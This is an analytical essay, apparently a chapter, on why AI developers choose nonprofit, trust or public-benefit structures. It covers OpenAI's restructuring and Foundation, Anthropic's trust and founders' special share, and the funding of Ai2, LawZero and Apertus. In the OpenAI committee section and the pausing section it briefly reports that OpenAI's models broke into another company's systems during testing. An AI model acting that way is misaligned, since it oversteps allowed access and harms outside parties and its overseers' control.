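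These figures imply that other donors gave much more later. Even if Musk had given his full $45 million by then, the total would have been about $64 million, with about $19 million from everyone else. The other donors eventually gave more than $90 million, so over $70 million of that came later. Perhaps they gave more because they could no longer rely on Musk, who had withheld funding during the quarrel over OpenAI's structure and left in February 2018. They may also have been impressed by OpenAI's software, which had beaten the best human players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017.

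In other ways the government failure account fits OpenAI badly. Weisbrod expected charities to provide a service first and governments to take over once enough voters wanted it, but investors' money replaced OpenAI's donations. Brockman's plan in July 2017 was closer to Weisbrod's sequence, with a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project" with question marks for a date.

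The founders also worried more about who would control the results of AI research than about how much of it governments funded. They wrote repeatedly in their emails about Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", whether DeepMind's or Musk's own. Unlike a park charity, a charity that exists to stop a rival from building AGI first has to keep up with that rival's spending.

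What OpenAI sells has become less like a collective good too. Anyone can use the methods a laboratory publishes, but a company can limit access to its models to people who pay. Sutskever told Musk early on that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, even if OpenAI kept the science to itself, and Musk agreed. OpenAI points to the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used in 2024, as one way it spreads that benefit. But subscriptions and business contracts are ordinary private goods, and Weisbrod expected few nonprofits in markets for those.

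### What the founders wanted

The committed-founder explanation predicts that people who believe in a cause will accept less money to advance it. OpenAI's founders put their purpose into its rules. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders disagreed about the legal form from the start. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a separate nonprofit would probably be better.

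By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit was still the right form. They discussed creating a for-profit, and in September Musk had a public benefit corporation registered for it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the company at first, and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever refused. They told Musk they would gladly give up shares and personal control to keep working together, but also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

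Musk then refused to give any more money until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and running costs. Musk owned no part of the nonprofit but could put its payroll at risk by withholding the next gift. Gifts carry this risk whatever their total. A shareholder who has already paid for shares can't take the money back from the company in a quarrel.

Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017 are probably the most informative documents, because Brockman wasn't writing them to persuade anyone. They rank three options:

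- a for-profit with a suitable control structure
- a nonprofit with a lot of funding
- leaving to start something else

Brockman also wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they became a for-profit three months later. In another line, he called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never deceived anyone.

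The founders seem to have been committed to building AGI, and by their own account to building it safely, but not to any particular legal form. Their behaviour fits Philipson and Lakdawalla's model quite well. In that model, a founder who values output chooses the nonprofit form while donations are available and has a reason to leave it when donations run short. The hope of large profits would also have given the founders a reason to leave, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts, and their correspondence isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

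Commitment didn't make labour cheap enough either. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing recruits to other employers, almost entirely because of pay. He still wanted to try to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, because that gave them "the moral high ground". He planned to grow from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. Like Uganda's church clinics, OpenAI was competing for staff with a richer employer, Google, which could pay researchers in shares. OpenAI said its 2025 restructuring was meant to attract and keep talent as well as raise capital.

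All of this correspondence needs careful reading, because both sides chose what to publish while they were in court. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the full notes of that call he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of essentially philanthropic company. In its first two collections, OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit, but it left out Brockman's worries about being dishonest with Musk. OpenAI published those lines in context in January 2026, after Musk's lawyers had obtained the notes and quoted from them. Some of the messages are also partly blacked out.

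The lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026 but didn't undo the restructuring. OpenAI filed for its share sale on 8 June, less than a month after one of its directors testified. In September, the Foundation still had its special shares and the company's charter was unchanged.

### What the Foundation can still do

The nonprofit still has power over the company mainly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, checked the concessions one by one in September.

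The Foundation's most basic power is its sole right to appoint the company's directors, which comes from a special class of shares. It can also remove directors, although Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that this right isn't exclusive. Selling ordinary shares reduces the Foundation's part of the profits, but it would still choose every director even if its stake fell from 22 percent to 10. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell important assets or create new shares that can elect directors.

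On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. These terms are a stronger version of the rule Altman proposed in 2015, because a contract and two attorneys general back them.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. At other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said that nobody in the company had resisted.

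The committee's two delays are evidence that the nonprofit has control, and few nonprofit owners of a company this valuable can offer anything similar. But nobody outside OpenAI knows when the delays happened, how long they lasted or how much they harmed the business. Managers may not have resisted because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has only asked for delays that did little harm. A better test would be a delay that lost OpenAI a big customer or let a competitor get ahead.

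Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that they had their own staff to check the company's work. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its powers, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation. The campaigners also want to know whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

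The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. The two directors it added over the summer joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director on both boards who thinks a model's release should be delayed would have to overrule a company they are also supposed to help succeed.

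Even a fully independent Foundation would have mixed incentives. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 22 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $275 billion. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $2.75 billion on paper. In March, it planned to spend at least $1 billion on grants over the following year. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't entirely solve this problem, because the Foundation could argue in good faith that the lost money would have cured diseases.

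OpenAI sees the same link as a strength. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the Foundation will have more to spend on its mission if the company does well. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a first commitment of $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, and called the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, some observers compare the arrangement to that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls a large drug company, although critics see important differences.

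At the trial Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. The objection seems right, because if the Foundation only made grants, OpenAI would be an ordinary company with a rich charitable shareholder. The Foundation's grants have also started slowly. The planned $1 billion is about 0.5 percent of a $200 billion stake, while American law requires private foundations to pay out 5 percent a year.

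OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This would be harder than any delay. A nonprofit funded by gifts could do it and disappoint only its donors and staff, but OpenAI now has investors who committed $122 billion in a single round. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but OpenAI had said little publicly about how it would keep it.

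The planned share sale could change the balance again. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the special shares and the committee's contract will survive it. The Foundation can refuse to give up those rights, and it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce the ones attached to its special shares. But nearly everyone who would make that decision for the Foundation also sits on the board of the company planning the sale.

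## Anthropic's founders and control without nonprofit status

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful case for separating the founder explanation from the tax explanation. It is a taxable public benefit corporation with shares on the stock market, so tax exemption can't explain why it has bound itself to a mission. But its founders left OpenAI because they worried about safety and thought it had become too commercial, and they gave a trust the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors.

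The founders' beliefs explain this structure much better than tax does. It is harder to know how Anthropic would behave if its mission became very expensive, because the sacrifices outsiders can measure are small for a company of its size.

### Who owns Anthropic and who elects its board

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81 billion at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Ownership and control are almost completely separate. The table uses figures from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

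| Holder | Share of the company's profits | Votes on general matters | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None | None |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the founders | Most of the rest | 49.9% | None without the founders |
| The founders' special share | None | 50.1% | Three |
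| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has elected four of the seven directors under rights it has held since February 2026. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty.

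One of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval, and the trust has no vote on most other questions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like a general governance body than one that can judge AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety.

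It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue them for losing money, but would have little reason to sue them for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

The founders' power comes from a special share held by a company the seven of them own together. Issuing new shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

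Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of this wealth. If all seven keep the pledge, they will give away about $112 billion in total and have about $4 billion each left. Their giving won't reduce their combined 50.1 percent of the vote, because it doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own.

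### What tax can and can't explain

The founders gave the trust control of the board without any tax reward for doing so, either for the company or for its investors.

Tax relief makes the founders' pledges cheaper. A founder who sells $100 of shares that cost almost nothing, and pays 24 percent tax on the gain, keeps $76. Giving the shares to charity instead avoids that tax, and if the founder's income tax rate is 40 percent, the deduction can save another $40. The gift then costs the founder $36, though limits on the deduction probably make the true cost higher. If Congress ended this relief, the founders might give less, but the trust could still elect four directors.

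Anthropic doesn't straightforwardly support the founders' account, which is meant to explain why some people accept the nondistribution constraint, because its founders never accepted it. One possible reason comes from Philipson and Lakdawalla's model, in which founders who value output choose the nonprofit form only when they can find donations. Donors could hardly have paid for Anthropic, which by Zinner's account has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The founders took on shareholders because they needed capital, but their beliefs led them to limit the shareholders' power.

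### Purpose as a substitute for shareholders

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out bad directors or sue them, and can align managers' interests with their own by paying them in shares. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so many economists expect its managers to be wasteful. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the legal scholars Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund argue that a credible purpose can replace much of this oversight and incentive, and they use Anthropic as their opening example. Their term "nonprofit enterprise" includes companies controlled by a nonprofit or a trust, even if those companies pay profits to shareholders.

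A stated purpose gives managers direction. Patagonia, a clothing company controlled by a nonprofit, had to choose between selling more clothes and doing less environmental damage. Its stated purpose is to save the planet, so it expanded its repair and second-hand programmes even though it knew they would reduce sales of new clothes. The choice would have been less clear to a manager told only to maximise shareholder value, because growth might also have damaged the brand.

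People also work harder for a cause they believe in, and bonuses can weaken that motivation. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which firms with a clear purpose tended to perform better financially. The link could partly run the other way, since it is easier to believe in the purpose of a firm that is doing well. They think nonprofits have an advantage here because staff can see that their work won't enrich shareholders, but Anthropic isn't a nonprofit and so lacks this advantage.

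Committed staff can also discipline their leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 730 of the 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, which it did within days. Hwang and Lund believe that the employees were protecting the mission from a misguided board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the revolt as evidence that the mission had lost to profit, because the employees had a stake in OpenAI's future profits and a job offer from Microsoft, its largest investor. Both motives led to the same action, so we can't tell from the revolt which was stronger. A threat by employees to leave over something that was making their shares more valuable would be much better evidence of commitment.

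Hwang and Lund turn to purpose because they think contract failure is not enough of an explanation. Foundations control companies that make beer, chocolate, furniture and car parts, all of which buyers can easily compare. Even where quality is hard to judge, as in colleges and hospitals, buyers now have rankings and inspections, and patients mostly choose a hospital for its location, its doctors and the insurance it accepts. Hwang and Lund don't think tax is a full explanation either, partly because many for-profit companies pay little tax.

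Contract failure applies better to AI than to beer. A business can test whether Claude writes good code, but it can't easily check how carefully Anthropic guards against a disaster. However, most of the people a disaster would harm aren't customers, so customers probably wouldn't pay much extra for a trust that protects those people.

Hwang and Lund's theory overlaps with the ideological entrepreneur account, and they cite Rose-Ackerman on the value of like-minded staff. The main difference is that James and Rose-Ackerman explain who starts an organisation, while Hwang and Lund explain how it can stay well run without shareholders in control. If Hwang and Lund are right, a strong purpose could keep an organisation going long after its founder has left.

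### A six-week delay

We would expect founders committed to a mission to sometimes choose it over money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders, wrote in September that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

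The November essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

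The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate, but it was probably modest. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during the delay, so it loses only the sales the next model would have added. If that model would have raised sales by 10 percent, the delay would cost about $780 million in revenue. Investors didn't seem worried. The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), though other news may have helped.

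The benefit may be small too, because rivals can keep working while Anthropic waits. Suppose the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2.5 days.

A little algebra shows what this would imply about a founder's motives. Let C be what each day of delay costs Anthropic, and V what its founders would sacrifice to postpone dangerous capabilities by a day. Delaying alone then makes sense when

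2.5V > 42C, or V > 16.8C

If every leading developer delayed together and each day of delay postponed the danger by a full day, V > C would be enough to justify the delay. The cost would probably also be lower, because no rival would gain ground. Founders whose V was ten times C would therefore support a joint delay but refuse to delay alone.

Anthropic's founders delayed alone anyway. Perhaps they value a few days very highly, or perhaps C was low. They may also have expected other companies to follow. Amodei calls this hope a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If other companies do follow, the delay could gain much more than the 2.5 days assumed here. But a practice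 that helps a company recruit may also raise its profits, so it is weaker evidence of sacrifice.

The same logic may explain why Anthropic does less voluntarily than it wants the law to require. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level once AI is improving itself, and the waits would then total only 12 weeks.

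Pausing isn't unique to Anthropic's founders. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's November delay is somewhat better evidence of commitment because it didn't follow an incident. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions.

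The delay is also weak evidence about the trust, because Amodei presents it as the company's own decision. A delay that the trust imposed on unwilling managers would be a better test.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call a company's gradual loss of its social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose an investor owns 100 shares worth $100 each, and a bidder offers $110 a share because it plans to save money on safety. The investor would give up $5,000 to stop the plan. But if their decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome, refusing to sell is worth 50 cents to them, while selling brings an extra $1,000, so most investors will sell. Directors who expect such a bid may cut safety themselves to keep their jobs, and many wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

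Anthropic is well protected against a takeover. A bidder who bought every ordinary share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and couldn't elect a director without the founders' special share.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that such defences target the wrong people. Anthropic depends on scarce researchers and on technology companies that supply its computing power, and it has given both groups a stake in its profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders", who don't need votes because they can leave or withhold what the company needs. Amazon and Google together have about 28 percent of Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces operated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). This gives the suppliers leverage, but Zinner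 points out that having contractual rights over Anthropic doesn't mean they have used them to pressure it.

Competition can also make the founders drift from the mission, even if no one pressures them. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei says the law should slow this kind of self-improvement loop. The founders would say that a careful company has to be near the front to influence the others. That may be true, but the argument also gives them a reason to keep racing whatever the risk, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are following the mission or drifting from it.

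The founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth help a little. A decision that lowers the share price by 1 percent costs each founder about $200 million today and would cost about $40 million after the gifts. But the charities that expect the donations would also lose money, so the founders face the same temptation as OpenAI's Foundation.

So far, Anthropic has seldom had to choose between its mission and staying in business. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and expects to keep another $117 billion from the November sale. Together, that could cover about three and a half years of commitments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue. With that much money, Anthropic can afford a six-week delay. Uganda's church clinics had far less to spare, so they faced a harder test when they received aid they could have spent on themselves.

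### The problem of studying a survivor

Anthropic is well known because it succeeded. It would look the same as it does now if 19 other AI companies with committed founders had failed. Its success shows that a mission and a trust are compatible with rapid growth, but not that they improve a company's chances.

Hwang and Lund's famous examples have the same problem. Hwang and Lund also cite broader evidence from Denmark, where about 1,400 foundations own businesses. Research by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found these businesses to be profitable over long periods. This is a much better sample, but some founders hand their company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, as the founder of Rolex did at the end of his life. Such companies can show that foundation control needn't ruin a good business. Anthropic's founders need to know more than that, because they set up their trust while the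 company was still young and had to raise enormous sums afterwards.

### If the founders leave or rivals get cheaper capital

The theories differ most clearly about what would happen after a change in Anthropic's leadership or its competitors.

| Change | Founders' account | Hwang and Lund's account |
|---|---|---|
| The founders leave | Fewer costly choices for the mission, unless their successors share their beliefs | Little change while staff still believe in the purpose |
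| They lose their 50.1 percent but still run the company | Little change while the trust supports them | Little change |
| A rival gets cheaper capital | Less spending on the mission, or slower growth | Motivated staff make up part of the difference |

If five of the seven founders left their joint company, the special share would lapse after 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. The trustees and their beliefs would matter much more than they do now. Trustees choose their own successors, much like the boards that kept Dutch religious schools open as religion declined. A trust could likewise preserve Anthropic's legal purpose while the company's managers became less willing to pay for it. One could test whether the founders' commitment matters by comparing how often the company delays a model before and after they leave, at times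 when delay is about equally expensive.

The founders could also lose control of the general vote by disagreeing with each other. Even then, the trust could keep a majority of directors who supported them. If the trustees also disagreed with them, the founders' beliefs would have much less influence on what Anthropic did.

A rival with cheaper capital would be a more ordinary threat. A committed day-care founder can survive higher costs by giving up profit, finding gifts or hiring staff who accept less pay. Anthropic's investors haven't given up their claim on profits and it has no significant gifts, so it would need lower staff costs, better products or investors who accept a lower return. For every $100 billion of capital, a rival that pays one percentage point less saves $1 billion a year. Google could be that rival, because it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. It is also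 one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it would gain from Anthropic's success as well as from beating it.

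## Ai2, LawZero and Apertus on gifts and public money

OpenAI and Anthropic took on shareholders because they wanted more computing power than donors would pay for. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), LawZero and the public institutions behind the Swiss model Apertus have no shareholders and rely on gifts and public money. None can afford to compete with the largest commercial developers on size.

Weisbrod's theory helps explain why people wanted these organisations. But governments now pay for much of their work, which better fits Salamon's view of nonprofits as the state's partners.

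### Who pays for them and what they make

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014 as a charity. Ai2 describes its mission as building AI research that anyone can study and extend, and making tools for scientists. It publishes the weights, training data and code of its best-known language models, the Olmo family. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a series of open releases covering model training, research agents and models that handle images as well as text. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes one of these releases, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, or weights.

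Allen's fortune paid for Ai2 at first. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pledged $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia pledged $77 million for a five-year Ai2 project to build open models for science, a total of about $30 million a year. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a climate model.

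The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 with just over 15 researchers. LawZero (2025) listed donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by the time of a later grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

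LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is a system that would answer questions truthfully without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it to check the behaviour of other AI systems. LawZero was still developing it in September 2026, when Fortin (2026) described the plans in *ALL IN 2026*.

That month Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). Riehl (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with two Canadian data centre companies.

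Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, so it is not a nonprofit's product in the usual sense. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. The wider programme behind it, the Swiss AI Initiative, started with about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million processor-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer.

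| | Ai2 | LawZero | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | American charity | Canadian nonprofit | Project of Swiss public institutions |
| Early money | Paul Allen's fortune | Foundations and rich donors | Federal research funds |
| Large recent support | $152 million over five years, half of it public | Up to C$300 million, all public | Public funds and computing time |
| Computing | Includes Nvidia hardware and Google credits | New infrastructure planned in Canada | Alps |
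| Main output | Open models, data and code | Safety research | Open multilingual models |

### What the money can buy

LawZero's public grant is larger than the roughly $135 million that OpenAI received in gifts as a nonprofit, but it would last less than two days at the rate OpenAI could use up cash in 2026.

The big technology companies spend even more. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter they spent about $91 million an hour. (Company filings don't separate AI from other data centres, so this overstates their spending on AI.)

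A developer can still train a useful model for much less. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the larger model takes about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or 8.8 million processor-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $18 million. If LawZero spent half its grant on computing at that price, it could pay for about six such runs.

Costs rise steeply with ambition, though. In a conventional design, the computation needed to train a model is roughly

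C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need 100 times as much computation. At the same price, it would cost $1.8 billion, far more than any of the three has.

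How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A student who wants to know how training data affects a model's behaviour may prefer a small open model to a large secret one, so Ai2 can do a lot of good without matching OpenAI. Apertus has to be good enough in the languages it covers that people choose it over a commercial model. LawZero has a harder problem, because it may be difficult for a system that checks other AI systems to detect what they are doing wrong if they are much more capable than it is.

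### Who else supplies these goods

An open model is close to a pure collective good. Once Ai2 has put the weights online, another download costs almost nothing, and it would be very hard to keep non-payers out. Meta, Alibaba and other companies have also released weights, often because free models bring in customers for something else they sell. Companies publish their full training data much less often, since doing so helps competitors and may invite copyright lawsuits.

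Ai2 therefore mostly serves people who want more openness than the market provides, including academic researchers and small laboratories. They are a small minority of voters, which fits Weisbrod's account well.

The climate project shows how a company and a nonprofit can divide the work. Google had already built NeuralGCM, an AI weather model. Ai2 is using Google's money and technical help to add the ocean to the model and produce climate projections for the next five to 50 years, and it plans to release the training code. Google could probably have paid its own staff to do this. It may have wanted Ai2's climate expertise, or thought scientists would trust the result more if it came from a nonprofit. The second reason would be a mild form of contract failure.

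Safety research is a collective good for a different reason. If LawZero finds a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving people, everyone is safer, including people who have never heard of it. Commercial developers also do safety research, and governments already fund some of it outside those companies. In 2025 Canada joined the British-led Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing time and access to private investors, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Its advisers include Bengio and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

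LawZero's research differs from existing work in its field. It aims at AI that doesn't act on its own, while the leading companies are building systems that do. LawZero serves what James calls differentiated demand, since more money for the companies' own safety teams wouldn't satisfy people who think the companies are building the wrong kind of system.

Apertus serves a minority most directly. About 40 percent of its training data is in languages other than English, and it covers Swiss German and Romansh, the latter being the main language of only about 0.5 percent of people in Switzerland. A company has little to gain from serving so few people. The Swiss state paid for Apertus, whereas Weisbrod's simplest model predicts that Romansh speakers would lose the vote and have to turn to a charity.

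Swiss politics probably explains the difference. The constitution makes Romansh a national language, and the country's main parties and language groups share power. Apertus seems to fit Lu's point about diversity and public spending under power-sharing. But Romansh wasn't the only reason to build it. Swiss universities also wanted a model they could study and control, and the project covers more than 1,000 languages, most of which have no voters in Switzerland.

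### When the dissatisfied are a majority

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, said AI is developing too fast. Only 8 percent said it is developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

A majority like this is hard to explain with the median-voter version of Weisbrod's theory, because a majority that wants more of something should be able to vote for it. If a government provides exactly what the median voter wants, no more than half of voters can want more. Suppose a town has seven voters, who want 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 AI safety inspectors respectively. If the town has only 4, five voters want more. Those five could vote for a fifth inspector, and four of them would then vote for a sixth. At 6, the median voter's choice, only three voters still want more.

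Weisbrod's more general premise is that governments make one decision for everybody, and people who dislike the decision look for something else. This is easier to reconcile with the poll, because those people can be a majority. Voters choose candidates for their positions on many issues at once, so a politician can win while ignoring what most people think about AI. Laws also take time to pass, and American voters have no say over AI developers in other countries, whose products might harm them just as much.

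The poll is also a poor measure of demand in Weisbrod's sense, which means what people want at the tax they would have to pay. Somebody can think AI is moving too fast and still not want to pay more tax, or give up a useful product, to slow it down. They may also be worried about losing their job, which safety research wouldn't prevent.

Even if all 64 percent wanted a slowdown, none of these organisations could give them one. LawZero can propose a safer design but can't make other companies use it. Ai2 might speed up AI development, because open models make it easier for everyone to build AI. Ai2 is closer to Weisbrod's original model than LawZero is, because it serves a minority that wants more of something the majority may want less of.

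Gifts don't reflect the size of the majority. The 64 percent in AP-NORC's poll correspond to about 170 million American adults. LawZero raised US$35 million from donors, about 20 cents for each of those adults, and a few foundations and rich people gave most of it. Free-riding is the obvious explanation, but it may also be that most of the 170 million have never heard of LawZero or would prefer a law to a charity.

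Unlike a minority, a majority might win, and governments would then pay for what charities had started. LawZero has already followed Weisbrod's sequence from charity to public money. Private donors funded its launch in June 2025. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named its work as a possible area for cooperation, and the large grant followed in September.

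But AP-NORC didn't poll the countries that paid, and those countries had motives besides worry about AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the grant as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A voter who doesn't care about safety but wants Canada to have its own AI industry could also support the grant.

### Would more public money crowd them out?

Weisbrod's model predicts that nonprofits will shrink if governments spend much more on AI, while Salamon would expect them to grow because governments would pay them to do the work.

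The grants so far mostly support Salamon. If every private donor stopped giving to LawZero because governments were now paying, it would lose about US$35 million and gain up to six times as much in public money. The NSF's money also went to Ai2 rather than to a rival government laboratory.

These grants are a biased sample, though, because one notices the nonprofits that won them. Much public money for AI goes elsewhere.

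| Programme | Who benefits | Probable effect on nonprofit developers |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grant | Ai2 | Pays them directly |
| Canadian and German grant | LawZero | Pays them directly |
| Alignment Project | Outside safety researchers | Funds some and competes with others for staff |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Public universities and their partners | Replaces them, if anyone would have built the same thing |
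| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | Small and medium-sized firms | Competes for staff and computing |
| Canadian support for Cohere | A commercial developer | Competes for staff and computing |

The Government of Canada (2025) set aside up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing, as much as LawZero might get from two countries combined. It also invested in a C$725 million computing project by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models. The Government of Canada (2025) said it wanted to help Cohere compete with well-funded foreign rivals.

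Programmes like these could crowd out nonprofits without satisfying any of their donors. A nonprofit that spends $30 million a year on researchers can employ 100 of them at $300,000 each. If subsidised companies push the cost up to $400,000, it can employ only 75 with the same gifts and grants. Uganda's Catholic bishops had the same worry when the government raised the pay of its own health workers.

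In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Ai2 is well placed to win some of the new money. But if the cuts fall on the laboratories that use its models, Ai2 could grow while the scientists it serves have less to spend.

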